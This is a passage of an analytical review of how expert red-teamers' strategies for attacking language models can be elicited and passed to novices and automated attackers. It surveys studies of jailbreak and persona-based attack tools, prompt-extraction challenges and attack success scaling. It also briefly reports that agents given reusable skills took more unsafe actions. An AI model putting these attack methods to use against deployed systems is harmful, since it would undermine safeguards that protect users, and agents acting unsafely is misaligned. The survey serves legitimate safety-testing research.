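Suppose a tester suspects that the model treats any mention of a criminal record as negative, even in a neutral statement. The tester fills in a template, and a language model writes a batch of neutral sentences that mention criminal records. The model under test labels each sentence. The tester marks each result as a pass, a failure or "not sure", then sorts the tests into folders. A diagram shows how many passes and failures each folder contains, so the tester can see which areas look weak and which they have barely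 tested. The tester can then refine the guess and ask for another batch.

Six employees of a technology company, including software engineers and project managers, each used AdaTest++ for 30 minutes. Three looked for bias in a commercial Microsoft model that labelled text as positive, negative or neutral. They started with 13 topics, such as age and body type. The other three started with only two examples and looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3.

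The three who tested the bot began with whatever came to mind. One saw a child's maths textbook nearby and asked the bot to do sums. Another asked about restaurants and travel, topics they often looked up with a search engine. Later, more of their ideas came from generated tests that surprised them. One person noticed the bot repeating a question as its answer, made a folder for this failure, and found more examples while testing something else.

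Some participants stayed with one subject, while others moved on after a few tests. One went from religion to Catholicism to news about female priests. Another guessed that the labelling model "would read negativity into the explanation" of a stigmatised situation, and tried this idea on one topic after another. When the participant applied it to criminal records, a single request produced eight failures. This was a strategy in the full sense, because the idea still worked when the subject and wording changed.

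On average, each participant saved about 50 tests, nearly half of them failures. The Microsoft model labelled neutral statements about mental illness and poverty as negative, and the bot got simple arithmetic wrong and invented restaurants. The models are now obsolete, and some of the failures were debatable even then. For example, when the bot named Radiohead the best band, Rastogi and colleagues counted it as unfair treatment of a social group, which seems a stretch. Participants who tested the bot marked an average of 6.3 tests "not sure", compared with 1.6 for those who tested the labelling model, partly because many questions put to the bot had no clear right answer.

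The templates directly produced 37% of the failures in both tasks. Less experienced people could therefore use the experts' strategies, but the study doesn't show whether this helped them find more failures, because nobody did the same task without the templates. Participants found roughly 0.8 failures a minute. In an earlier study, users of the original AdaTest found between 0.6 and 2 a minute, but their task was easier because they were given a topic and some tests to start from.

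Participants also created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped, which suggests they had covered a small part of what there was to find. Ecologists use a similar idea to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then count how many turn up in a second catch. If one tester finds *a* kinds of failure, another finds *b*, and they have *m* in common, a rough estimate of the total is *ab*/*m*. For example, if each tester finds six kinds and they have one in common, the estimate is 36.

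The formula assumes that the testers search independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. The estimate will be too low if both testers find the same easy failures, and too high if their different experiences lead them to search in different places, as with DeVos and colleagues' participants. Even so, the estimate is a better basis for deciding when to stop than a tester's feeling that they are finished.

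### What generated tests didn't fix

AdaTest++ made tests easy to create, but participants still tended to look for evidence that they were right. One person who suspected bias against Mormons asked only for sentences that were biased against Mormons. If the model labels such a sentence negative, it may be reacting to the hostile wording rather than to the word "Mormons". A fair test would use neutral sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Two other people, who thought the bot was bad at arithmetic, didn't save the sums it got right, so a colleague who saw only their folders would think the bot was worse at arithmetic than it was.

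Rastogi and colleagues note that participants in Cabrera and colleagues' study also fitted evidence to their existing hypotheses. So the effort of testing can't be the only reason people do it badly. A simple remedy would be for the tool to write a matched set of tests that should pass if the tester's guess is right, and to save every result automatically.

Some participants couldn't turn a hunch into a request. The person testing religious bias said, "There is a goldmine in here somewhere", but didn't know how to phrase it. This looks like tacit knowledge, but the hunch may also have been wrong, and the tester couldn't find out until they put it into words. Participants who got stuck this way often wrote tests by hand, which suggests that producing an example can be easier than describing the category it belongs to. An interviewer trying to draw out an expert's knowledge could therefore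 ask for several examples first and then look for what they have in common.

Participants also had trouble sorting their tests into smaller groups. Some saw several reasonable ways to do it and spent time choosing, while others gave up. They also didn't know when they had enough evidence to accept a guess and move on. A tester with many generated tests could set a threshold in advance, for instance by planning to run 40 matched pairs and drop the guess if the model treats the two inputs differently in fewer than five pairs.

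### What experts don't think to test

Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) point out in *End-User Audits* that audits carried out only by technical experts can test only the hypotheses those experts think of. They built a tool, IndieLabel, so that people without technical training could audit a whole system instead of reporting single incidents. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they applied it to Perspective API, a widely used system that helps websites moderate comments.

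An audit on this scale normally requires someone to rate thousands of comments. With IndieLabel, the user rates a small number, and the tool predicts how they would rate the rest from patterns of agreement among the many people whose ratings are in the system's training data. Streaming services use the same method, collaborative filtering, to recommend films. IndieLabel then shows the user topics on which they would probably disagree with the system, along with likely errors, and helps them write a report.

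Seventeen people without technical training looked for errors in a system that flags hateful comments. They found problems that formal audits had already identified, and some that had received little attention. The system failed to flag veiled forms of hate that add to stigma, and it wrongly flagged slurs that the communities they once targeted have reclaimed. An expert could miss the second problem. Starting with a list of slurs seems sensible, but a tester who doesn't know how a community uses a word would count every flagged comment as a success.

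Lam and colleagues' results support their claim that users widen the search, but don't show that experts with the same tool would have missed these problems. The participants also didn't rely on experience alone, because IndieLabel pointed them to topics where they were likely to disagree with the system.

Tools can influence what people find in other ways. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for gender bias in an image-captioning model, each using one of three interfaces. People who could cover parts of an image tested which details, such as an object in the background, affected the caption. People who could filter the captions by their text noticed broader differences in the language used about men and women. If they had chosen their own tools, an observer might have attributed the difference to talent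 or personal style. Anyone studying expert red teamers should therefore record which tools they use as well as what they say.

None of these researchers gave experts and ordinary users the same model, tool and amount of time, so their studies can't show which group finds more errors. They do suggest that the two groups start from different knowledge. The experts in Rastogi and colleagues' study often began with known weaknesses of language models, such as negation and sarcasm, while the users in DeVos and colleagues' study mostly began with unfairness they had seen or heard about. There was some overlap, since several of the experts also tested stereotypes and the users had their own theories about how algorithms work. Both groups were prone to seeing what they expected, so technical training doesn't seem to prevent this.

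Either kind of knowledge is easy to share once someone has put it into words. A novice can follow a template for testing reclaimed slurs as easily as one for testing negation. But AdaTest++'s templates came from six researchers in the same field, so they leave out anything that none of the six thought to try. If a project interviews only experts, the people who use its results may overlook the same failures those experts do.

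## Experiments on passing expert knowledge to novices and language models

Getting a strategy from an expert is useful only if it helps someone else do better. The main experiments on this question come from mathematics tutoring, software development and professional tasks for AI agents, not from red teaming. Researchers compared people or models that received guidance with others that didn't.

The broadest evidence comes from training studies. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon's meta-analysis found that training based on cognitive task analysis produced a large average gain over training whose designers chose the content in other ways. The gain varied substantially with the type of analysis and the setting, and 20 studies are too few to explain much of that variation. Careful elicitation seems worth the effort, but the average doesn't show whether trainees learn more from an expert interview than from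 a record of what the expert did. This matters for red teamers because logs already record much of their work.

### Teachers' own steps and steps inferred from their replies

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using conversations in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics and a tutor has to reply. Wang and colleagues had already interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and condensed their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. They had also asked expert teachers to write replies to the mistakes.

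Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to infer the decisions that experts make before replying. Each conversation included a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake. The list they later showed to novices had eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one list without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations but limited to three steps, the same number as in the teachers' own list.

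The researchers then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics. Each person received one set of steps or none, saw three examples of expert replies, and replied to five mistakes. Separately, GPT-4o used each set of steps to reply to 122 mistakes. GPT-4o also rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and it rated its own replies for sounding human.

| Guidance | Novices | Experts' lead over novices (points) | Model's gain over no guidance (points) |
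|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 | – |
| Teachers' three steps | 87 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Model's steps, no conversations | 85 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Model's steps from conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Model's steps from conversations, no limit | 91 | −0.09 | 0.72 |

The steps inferred from conversations, with no limit on their number, did best in both tests. Compared with the teachers' steps, they narrowed the experts' lead over novices by a further 0.52 points (p < 0.01) and raised the model's score by 0.25 points (p = 0.004).

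Novices who used them scored about as well as the experts, but the 95% confidence interval for the experts' lead runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so the experts may still have been somewhat better. The type of guidance also had a small effect compared with the differences between individual replies, explaining about 1% of the variation in the experts' lead in a simple regression.

It is less clear that the teachers' own steps helped novices at all. In the same regression, novices who used them didn't differ significantly from unguided novices at the 5% level. Each group began with 100 people, and the researchers removed anyone who couldn't identify which steps they had been shown. Unguided novices had no steps to remember, so that group lost only one person while the others lost between 6 and 15. Removing inattentive people mostly from the guided groups could make guidance look more helpful than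 it was. The removals probably don't explain the gap between the teachers' steps and the inferred ones, because those two groups lost similar numbers.

### What the extra points measured

Most of the advantage over the teachers' steps came from tone. Novices who used the inferred steps scored 0.82 points higher for caring. The implied difference for usefulness was only about 0.2 points and wasn't significant. Cho and colleagues conclude that the clearest gains were in how tutors communicated. About 60% of replies from novices who used the inferred steps opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% in the group whose steps came from the model without conversations.

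A novice who is told to begin with praise can do so without understanding the child's mistake. The experiment also didn't measure whether children learned more from the replies.

Cho and colleagues take their results as support for Polanyi's idea that experts know more than they can tell. But the teachers had mentioned encouragement in their three-step framework, as one of ten options for a strategy, where a novice could easily overlook it. The framework may have failed because it listed options instead of giving instructions. If so, a better editor could have fixed it without any conversations.

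The other groups help to separate these explanations. Novices given steps inferred from the same conversations but condensed into three did no better than those given the teachers' steps. Neither did novices given nine steps that the model wrote without the conversations. Neither the conversations nor a longer list was enough alone, and the best result came from having both. However, novices saw only one version of each set of steps, so some of the difference could come from one unusually well-written list.

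The scoring also deserves some caution, because GPT-4o inferred the steps, wrote replies and scored them. As a check, eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies, some written by the model and some by humans. Their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's for caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well for usefulness (0.54). The main pattern held when a model from another company did the scoring, and when two newer Claude models carried out the whole parallel test. With the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the teachers' steps produced better replies than the inferred steps did. A red team that wants to extract strategies from its logs should therefore use a strong model.

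Cho and colleagues also tried general tips on correcting students, taken from two universities' websites. In the test with GPT-4o, these tips scored about as well overall as the inferred steps. The inferred steps scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher for usefulness, while the general tips scored at least as high for caring. Without this comparison, readers could easily have credited expert teachers with an improvement that ordinary advice could also produce. An experiment on red teamers' strategies needs a group given general advice for the same reason.

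### Written strategies for programmers

Debugging is closer to a red teamer's search than tutoring is. In *Explicit Programming Strategies*, LaToza, Arab and colleagues (2019) gave 28 developers two 30-minute tasks. Half worked as they liked, and the other half received written strategies and software that tracked which step they had reached. The strategies came from published methods, not from interviews with particular experts, so the experiment tests whether written strategies help but not whether they can be elicited from experts.

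The defect in the debugging task made a snake in a simple game move only diagonally. Guided developers received a written strategy for starting from the faulty output and working backwards, checking each line that could have caused it. Thirteen of the 14 unguided developers started from the program's input and followed it forwards. Guided developers made significantly more progress (p = 0.0008), and nine of the 14 at least found the defect. Of the 16 people across both groups who searched forwards at some point, only three found the defect and none fixed it.

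Seven of the people who searched forwards had said beforehand that they had experience working backwards. They may have known the right strategy but failed to choose it. A written strategy could similarly help experienced red teamers by reminding them of an approach they know but seldom use.

The other task was to build a text box that suggests ways to complete a word. The strategy was to write tests first and then code that passes them. Guided developers wrote more tests but didn't meet significantly more of the requirements. Writing tests was part of the strategy, so the extra tests show mainly that they followed it. A red team could similarly mistake following a strategy for success if it counted how many approaches its novices tried instead of how many failures they found.

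People's opinions of the guidance were not a reliable measure of its value. All 14 guided developers found the debugging strategy helpful, including the five who made no progress. One also said the instructions made them "hesitant to trust my instinct". This could be an acceptable drawback for a beginner, but an expert with good instincts might lose more than they gain.

In *An Exploratory Study of Writing and Revising Explicit Programming Strategies*, Arab, LaToza and Ko (2020) asked 19 experienced developers to write down a strategy for one of three programming tasks, then had 15 other developers try the strategies and comment on them. All 19 wrote a strategy, ranging from 4 to 78 lines, but 74% agreed that it took a lot of concentration and effort. More than half had trouble making a strategy both general enough to reuse and specific enough to help. One observed that many crucial steps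 are "instinctively done" and easy to overlook.

Arab and colleagues concluded that authors need a lot of feedback from users with different backgrounds. LaToza and colleagues ran more than 15 pilot sessions before they were confident that developers could follow their materials. One interview with a red teamer is therefore unlikely to produce a usable strategy. The interviewer should give a draft to novices, see where they get stuck, and take their questions back to the expert. The 2020 study had no comparison group, though, so it doesn't show how much the finished strategies helped.

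### Instruction files for AI agents

Companies now pass know-how to AI agents through "skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Each combination attempted 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had selected for each task. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

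This is encouraging, but the benchmark probably overstates how much a typical skill helps, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between conditions. Many of the most helpful skills also contained working scripts, details of a data source or the exact file format that the automatic check required, all of which are easy to write down. The results are less informative about whether a skill can convey judgement, such as when to abandon a line of questions.

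Seven of the tasks concerned cybersecurity, and skills raised their average pass rate from 29.5% to 48.4%. The rate rose from zero to 81.5% on a task about detecting intruders but fell by 7.4 points on another security task, apparently because the skill directed agents to a tool they couldn't debug. These tasks had a known goal and a definite test of success, whereas a red teamer often doesn't know what failure to look for.

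Skills reduced the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. In these cases, Li and colleagues found skills that prescribed an unnecessarily elaborate method or replaced a better one that the agent would otherwise have used. The common problem was a single "correct" procedure with no indication of when it didn't apply. Interviewers ask for this information in the last pass of a Critical Decision Method interview, so that pass is worth keeping even when time is short.

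Performance improved by 19.0 points on tasks with compact documents and 21.5 points on tasks with standard-length ones, but by only 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest documents. Five tasks are too few to be conclusive, and harder tasks may tend to have longer documents. Still, a red team that wants to help an agent should probably give it a few relevant strategies instead of everything its experts know.

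Li and colleagues also had agents write skills for themselves before attempting the tasks. These agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no skills. Bad advice can't fully explain the drop, because in 10 of the 12 records that the researchers checked from two of the three setups, the agent never looked at the skills it had been given. In other cases, writing the skill interfered with doing the task, or the skill contained a mistake stated confidently.

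Model-written skills can do much better when they draw on more than the model's general knowledge. In *Skill∞* (2026), a system that automatically improves its instructions reached a pass rate of 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for skills selected by people, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills that the agent wrote for itself. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026). Similarly, in the tutoring study, GPT-4o's steps were better when it had seen examples of expert replies.

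*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found much less benefit from giving coding agents files that describe a software project. Agents were slightly more successful with files written by the project's developers and slightly less successful with files written by language models, but neither difference was statistically significant. The agents generally followed the instructions, tested more and explored more widely, which raised the cost without making them reliably more successful. The study recommends including only specific instructions that the agent couldn't get from the code. For a red-teaming agent, that would mean leaving out attacks the model already knows and concentrating on what the expert noticed and why they changed their approach.

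Turning a record into instructions can also make agents less safe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents took more unsafe actions when they received harmless past experience as reusable instructions than when they received the original records of it. One possible reason is that instructions omit the circumstances in which an action was appropriate. Developers of red-teaming agents should check for this effect, since those agents need to stay within agreed limits while they attack.

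### What red teamers' logs could teach

The tutoring experiment suggests that novices and machines may learn more from logs of expert sessions than from interviews. But GPT-4o's input included both a novice's and an expert's reply to the same mistake, which made the difference between the replies easier to find.

Ordinary red-team logs don't contain such pairs, because two testers' conversations diverge after the first message. A researcher could create them by stopping a logged conversation at an interesting point and asking several experts and novices what they would send next. Sending each suggestion to the target model would show which ones worked. This method would also put experts and novices in the same situation, which none of the interview studies did.

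Successes would be much rarer than in tutoring, where every conversation came with an expert reply worth imitating. At the 4.0% success rate of unaided testers in the shopping-assistant study, 320 attacks would include only about 13 successes. Experts would presumably do better, but many of their useful messages would still produce no failure. For example, a question that reveals where a model's limit lies may look unproductive. Giving a language model only the successful messages would leave out the search that led to them.

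LaToza and colleagues warn that nobody can objectively infer a strategy from actions, because different strategies can lead to the same actions. For example, a red teamer who starts a new conversation after a refusal may think the earlier messages made the model more likely to refuse, or may want to check whether the refusal was a fluke. A novice who learns only to restart after refusals doesn't learn why the expert did it. The best approach may be to have a language model propose strategies from the log and then ask the expert to correct them, which should be easier for the expert than describing them from scratch. Cho and colleagues didn't test this combination.

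Targets also change, because a developer may train its next model on the failures in the logs, whereas children will make much the same arithmetic mistakes next year. *Trace2Skill* (2026) provides some evidence that guidance can remain useful when the model changes. It distils skills from many records of agents' work, and these skills often helped other models, in one case by 57.65 percentage points. However, the model that changed was the one doing the task, and a red team needs its strategies to keep working when the model under attack changes. A fair experiment would therefore use a target released after the experts' sessions.

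Red teaming has one advantage over tutoring for such experiments, because researchers can often count failures instead of asking a model to rate how good a message sounds. But they would need many attempts to detect a small improvement. If a strategy raised the success rate from 4% to 6%, an experiment would need about 1,900 independent attempts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other.

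The researchers should also count how many different failures each group finds, in case a shared strategy narrows the search. All 14 guided developers in the debugging experiment used the strategy they were given, which was fine because they were looking for a single bug.

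## Automated red teaming built on human strategies

Developers have been building human strategies into automated red-teaming tools for years, though rarely by interviewing experts. In a typical tool, an attacker model writes an input, the target model replies, and a judge model scores the reply. The attacker then uses the score to write its next input. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 were automated and 38 used human attackers.

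### Catalogues and worked examples

The most direct way to reuse human know-how is to catalogue techniques. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe a product from their company, Dreadnode, that includes more than 45 kinds of attack, 450 ways of altering a message and 130 scoring methods. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses, combines and runs the attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues report that this reduces weeks of work to hours, and that about 85% of the attacks succeeded in their test of Meta's Llama Scout. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and a test on one model doesn't show how long the same people would have taken without the product.

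The catalogue includes people's techniques but omits most of their judgement about when to use them. Pairing each attack with a single alteration already gives more than 20,000 combinations, so a lot depends on which ones the agent chooses. An expert who had tested similar models might know that most of these combinations weren't worth trying.

Other developers put worked examples into the attacker's instructions. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that use examples selected by people. The attacker can imitate the wording and the order of steps, but a finished example usually omits the dead ends and what the tester noticed along the way. Feffer and colleagues found some instructions for human testers that contrasted valid findings with invalid ones, whereas examples for agents mostly showed a successful attack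 to copy.

The instructions for people usually stated a goal and some rules, such as not deleting data, and some left the method entirely to the tester. The instructions for agents often specified the format of every input and output, and many told the agent that it was an expert without saying what an expert would do. Feffer and colleagues concluded that people "translate context into attack strategies through judgment", while agents need someone to spell out the methods.

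They based this conclusion on the texts of the instructions, not on a test of people against agents. An organiser might leave out the method because testers can work it out, or because nobody has managed to write it down. Their simulations give the conclusion some support. When they gave a small language model instructions adapted from human exercises, its first attempts failed, and they had to add an automatic process for refining them. Even then, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The same pattern appeared with a frontier model as the attacker, so the way people wrote the instructions still affected a stronger attacker's results.

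Specifying a different kind of harm also changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching to a different target model (1.31). People who automate the attacks therefore still influence the results by choosing which harms to look for.

### Grids and expert personas

One participant in Inie and colleagues' interviews made a spreadsheet that crossed ways of attacking a model with personal attributes. Rainbow Teaming and its successor RainbowPlus automate a similar grid, with kinds of risk along one side and styles of attack along the other. An attacker model rewrites a starting prompt to fit a cell, and the tool saves prompts that succeed. Automation removes the hours of writing and judging that the spreadsheet required. But people still choose the rows and columns, and the tool doesn't record why they chose them or what they left out.

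*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding a persona to this grid would help. GPT-4o served as attacker, target and judge. As attacker, it rewrote each prompt as a particular character might, using a description of that character's background and behaviour. The researchers planned 2,000 prompts for each condition.

| Persona added to the grid | Successful attacks | Variety of wording (0 to 1) |
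|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist ("expert") | 18% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist ("expert") | 28% | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| Experts generated by the model | 23% | 0.62 |
| Ordinary users generated by the model | 15% | 0.67 |

The expert personas succeeded more often than the ordinary-user personas. But the researchers wrote the four fixed personas themselves and had GPT-4o generate the rest, so no red teamer contributed a strategy. The experiment shows only that describing an expert to a model can improve its attacks, perhaps by drawing on what the model had already learned.

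The two fixed experts also differed by ten percentage points, twice the gap between the political strategist and the ordinary users. The details of a persona may therefore matter more than whether its author calls it an expert. Both fixed experts made the wording less varied, much as experienced testers in the fake-news study tended to copy attacks already in circulation. The generated experts avoided this, perhaps because the tool could keep replacing them. But the measure of variety counts repeated words, so it can't show whether a tool found more kinds of failure.

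Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) extended the work in a second paper, *PersonaTeaming*. They tested six target models and asked 11 industry practitioners to write their own personas while thinking aloud. Some practitioners wrote as "I" and others described a third person. They were more reluctant to escalate towards harmful content when writing in the first person. The practitioners said the tool's suggestions gave them new ideas even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely.

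This brings the method closer to real elicitation, since each persona comes from a practitioner. The practitioners found the results useful, but such opinions are weak evidence. LaToza and colleagues found that some developers praised a debugging strategy even though they made no progress with it. A stronger test would compare personas based on interviews with successful red teamers against personas invented by a model, using the same target and number of attempts.

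### What a tool remembers

Some tools add to their own knowledge as they work. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) searches recent research papers for attack methods, writes code for the promising ones and tries them on a sample of harmful requests. If a method succeeds on less than 30% of the sample, the tool tries to improve it before adding it to its library of attacks. A separate agent then chooses among the methods, using a record of which combinations have worked and how many queries they needed.

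This captures what researchers have published but misses what practitioners know and haven't written down. The 30% threshold could also exclude a method that rarely works but finds failures that no other method finds.

Zhou and colleagues report that their tool, *AutoRedTeamer*, succeeded more often than the others on every model they tested, but their figures contradict this. It led on Llama 3.1 70B, with 82% against 67% for the next best, but on GPT-4o it reached 69% while an earlier tool reached 76%. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are more relevant to the value of human work. A fixed set of templates named after Pliny the Prompter, a well-known human red teamer, succeeded 14% of the time. That was half of *AutoRedTeamer*'s 28%, but none of the other four automated tools exceeded 5%.

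*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, July 2026) proposes sorting automated tools by what they keep for reuse. Some keep prompts that worked, or an attacker model trained on them. Grid-based tools keep an archive of varied attacks, and tools like *AutoRedTeamer* keep strategies, memories and toolboxes. Others keep whole attack programs. Mao and colleagues argue that all of these record what worked but not the conditions that made it work. If a saved attack then fails on a new version of the target, testers can't tell whether the developer has fixed the weakness or the attack just doesn't suit the new situation.

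Their own tool instead stores explanations of why each attack works, along with the conditions the attack needs and the evidence that would refute the explanation. Dana, the invented red teamer who tested a contract assistant, could have recorded her finding this way. Her explanation would be that the assistant reports checks it has not made, and the condition would be that part of the contract is missing. If the assistant noticed the missing part and still claimed to have read it, that would refute her explanation.

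One AI agent must commit to a hypothesis before a second agent designs the attack, which makes it harder to invent a reason afterwards. A third agent then compares the result with the hypothesis. To qualify for reuse, an explanation needs at least one successful attack, three confirmations and a score of at least 0.6 on (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *c* is the number of confirmations and *n* the number of conclusive tests. An explanation with three confirmations passes the score threshold if it has one refutation (4/6, or 0.67) but fails if it has two (4/7, or 0.57).

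Mao and colleagues tested what the tools had retained on held-out tasks from three benchmarks, allowing one attempt per task and no further search. Their tool succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five earlier tools. Some of that lead may come from the models, because their tool searched for weaknesses using Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the earlier ones used Qwen 3.7 Max. Replaying the attacks published with the benchmarks averaged 37.0%, better than any of the earlier tools. Those attacks were designed for the benchmarks, which gave them an advantage, but the result suggests that what a tool learns from its own searches can be less effective than a good existing list of attacks.

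The tool includes a critic, an agent that reviews the accumulated evidence every ten rounds and looks for gaps and poor hypotheses. Removing the critic reduced success during the search only slightly, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but reduced success on the new tasks by 17.8 percentage points. A red team trying to capture a strategy would therefore have concluded that the critic barely helped if it had measured only success during the search.

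### Manual and automated attempts

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks also comes from Dreadnode. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, which the company ran on its own site over 400 days. Most of the challenges involved getting a language model to reveal hidden information. People who used automation on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand.

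The automated group included 187 cases in which someone combined automated and manual sessions, and 63.1% of these succeeded. Of the 160 purely automated cases, 76.9% succeeded. People may have turned to automation only after failing by hand, so the lower rate in the mixed cases doesn't show that combining the two methods is worse.

Reweighting the manual results to match the challenges on which people used automation leaves the manual success rate at roughly 48%, so differences between the challenges don't explain the gap. Differences between the users are a more serious problem. People who can write a script may also be better at attacking models, and they have shown some willingness to put in effort. Mulla and colleagues had no record of who used automation, so they inferred it from the logs, partly from the number of requests. Someone who sent five messages and gave up would usually have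 counted as a manual failure.

Automated sessions also contained far more attempts. Mulla and colleagues give averages of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones, but the first figure can't be right, because 868 automated sessions of that size would contain nearly twice as many attempts as the whole dataset. Their totals imply an average of about 70 at most. About 2% of all messages succeeded. At that rate, eight independent tries would succeed at least once 15% of the time, and 70 tries would do so 75% of the time. Automation could therefore have a big advantage even if its messages were no better than the manual ones.

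Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for successful automated ones. As Mulla and colleagues point out, few people would write a script for a challenge they could solve in two minutes, so the two medians cover different kinds of task.

The attacks that the study classed as automated also often involved a good deal of human strategy. Dreadnode supplied sample code for sending messages, and users could decide what to vary and when to change their approach. The results are good evidence that persistence helps, but little evidence of how a machine would do without a person directing it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that human and automated attacks are difficult to compare because human competitors vary widely in skill and a human attempt costs far more than an automated one.

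A fixed set of challenges also leaves out the work of deciding what to test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) accepts that automated attackers find more vulnerabilities on the main benchmarks, and do so faster and more cheaply. But it argues that this doesn't show they can replace people, because each benchmark specifies in advance which harms, attacks and settings count. It compares this to medical trials that excluded women, where measuring the participants more carefully couldn't have revealed effects in women. This is a fair objection to claims about replacement, but it doesn't show that human red teams would notice the missing harms, since they often work from a fixed list too.

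### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Panfilov and colleagues studied how attack success changes as models improve. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, using four automated methods that imitate human red teamers. They used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, as a rough measure of capability. More capable models were better attackers, and attack success fell steeply once the target's score passed the attacker's.

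They described the relationship with a curve. If *a* is the attacker's exam score, *t* the target's and *s* the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds, then

logit(*s*) = 1.73 × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] − 0.79,

where logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). These are the values for the median target. An attacker and a target with equal scores give a success rate of about 31%, counting a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

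The researchers then used the curve to forecast how human red teamers would do, assuming a person would score 89.8% on the exam. This person would succeed on about 64% of requests against a model that scores 80%, and about 11% against one that scores 95%. Panfilov and colleagues concluded that human red teaming will become less effective as models surpass people.

That may be true, but they didn't test any people, and an exam score is a poor measure of skill at red teaming. A person can apply what they learn from one request to the next, whereas the automated attackers treated each request separately. People can also use AI assistants, so their abilities may improve as models do. The curve didn't fit even all the models, since four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores would predict.

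In the same study, some of the four methods, all designed by human researchers, succeeded against targets that were further ahead of the attacker than the other methods could overcome. A better method can therefore make up for some lack of capability, which is a reason to keep looking for good strategies. Success was also more closely related to scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy than to scores in science and mathematics. That is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that testing a model through conversation resembles interviewing or persuading a person in some ways.

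### Whether machines still need experts' strategies

Some researchers think automation should help human red teamers work better instead of replacing them. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, compare red teaming to content moderation. Social media companies automated much of their moderation to save money and process more posts. Moderators then faced pressure to work faster, and software that wrongly flagged harmless posts could add to their workload.

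Zhang and colleagues want tools that leave difficult judgements to people and help them develop their skills. For example, software could introduce new red teamers to disturbing material gradually, or write variations on an expert's prompt. They also argue that standard attacks will miss harms that depend on a community's own norms. They argue from the analogy and don't measure whether automation has made red teamers less skilled. But the analogy does point to a real danger that newcomers will never get the practice that produces experts if machines do all the routine testing.

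One person Ren and colleagues interviewed in China gave a more practical reason to involve experts. In a new field, an automated tool has no data or templates to learn from, so this participant wanted specialists to provide the first examples and principles. The tool might not need the experts once it had enough data of its own.

Machines can find failures that people would be unlikely to discover. Panfilov and colleagues note that automated methods with access to a model's internal workings find strange, unnatural inputs that human red teamers often miss. Interviewing experts could not have revealed those inputs, because no expert knew them. Mao and colleagues' agents also arrived at 117 explanations of why attacks worked, without anyone interviewing a red teamer.

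But Panfilov and colleagues also list strategies that people discovered and automated tools didn't find on their own. Many of these also worked on other models. That was in 2025, and today's models are much better at inventing strategies, so the list may well be shorter now.

When a machine produces a human-like strategy, it has usually drawn on human work. Language models learn from text that includes years of public discussion about red teaming, and *AutoRedTeamer* also reads research papers. For some tasks, Mao and colleagues supplied examples from a public competition to every tool they compared. These results therefore don't show that a machine would reach the same strategies without human help.

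For a red team deciding whether to interview its experts, though, the origin of a strategy matters less than whether the attacker model can already use it. If the model can already escalate a request in small steps, an expert's description of that tactic adds nothing. The model is more likely to lack an expert's sense of which odd replies deserve a second look, and that sense is harder for it to find by searching.

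Experts' knowledge of what counts as a failure is probably the hardest part of their expertise to replace. An automated search can learn only from failures that its judge recognises. For example, a judge that can't distinguish reclaimed slurs from abuse would never reward the attacker for finding that a system wrongly flags them. Running the search for longer won't fix this, but someone from a community that uses these words could explain the problem in a few minutes. Interviewing experts about how they judge replies may therefore be more useful than interviewing them about how they attack.

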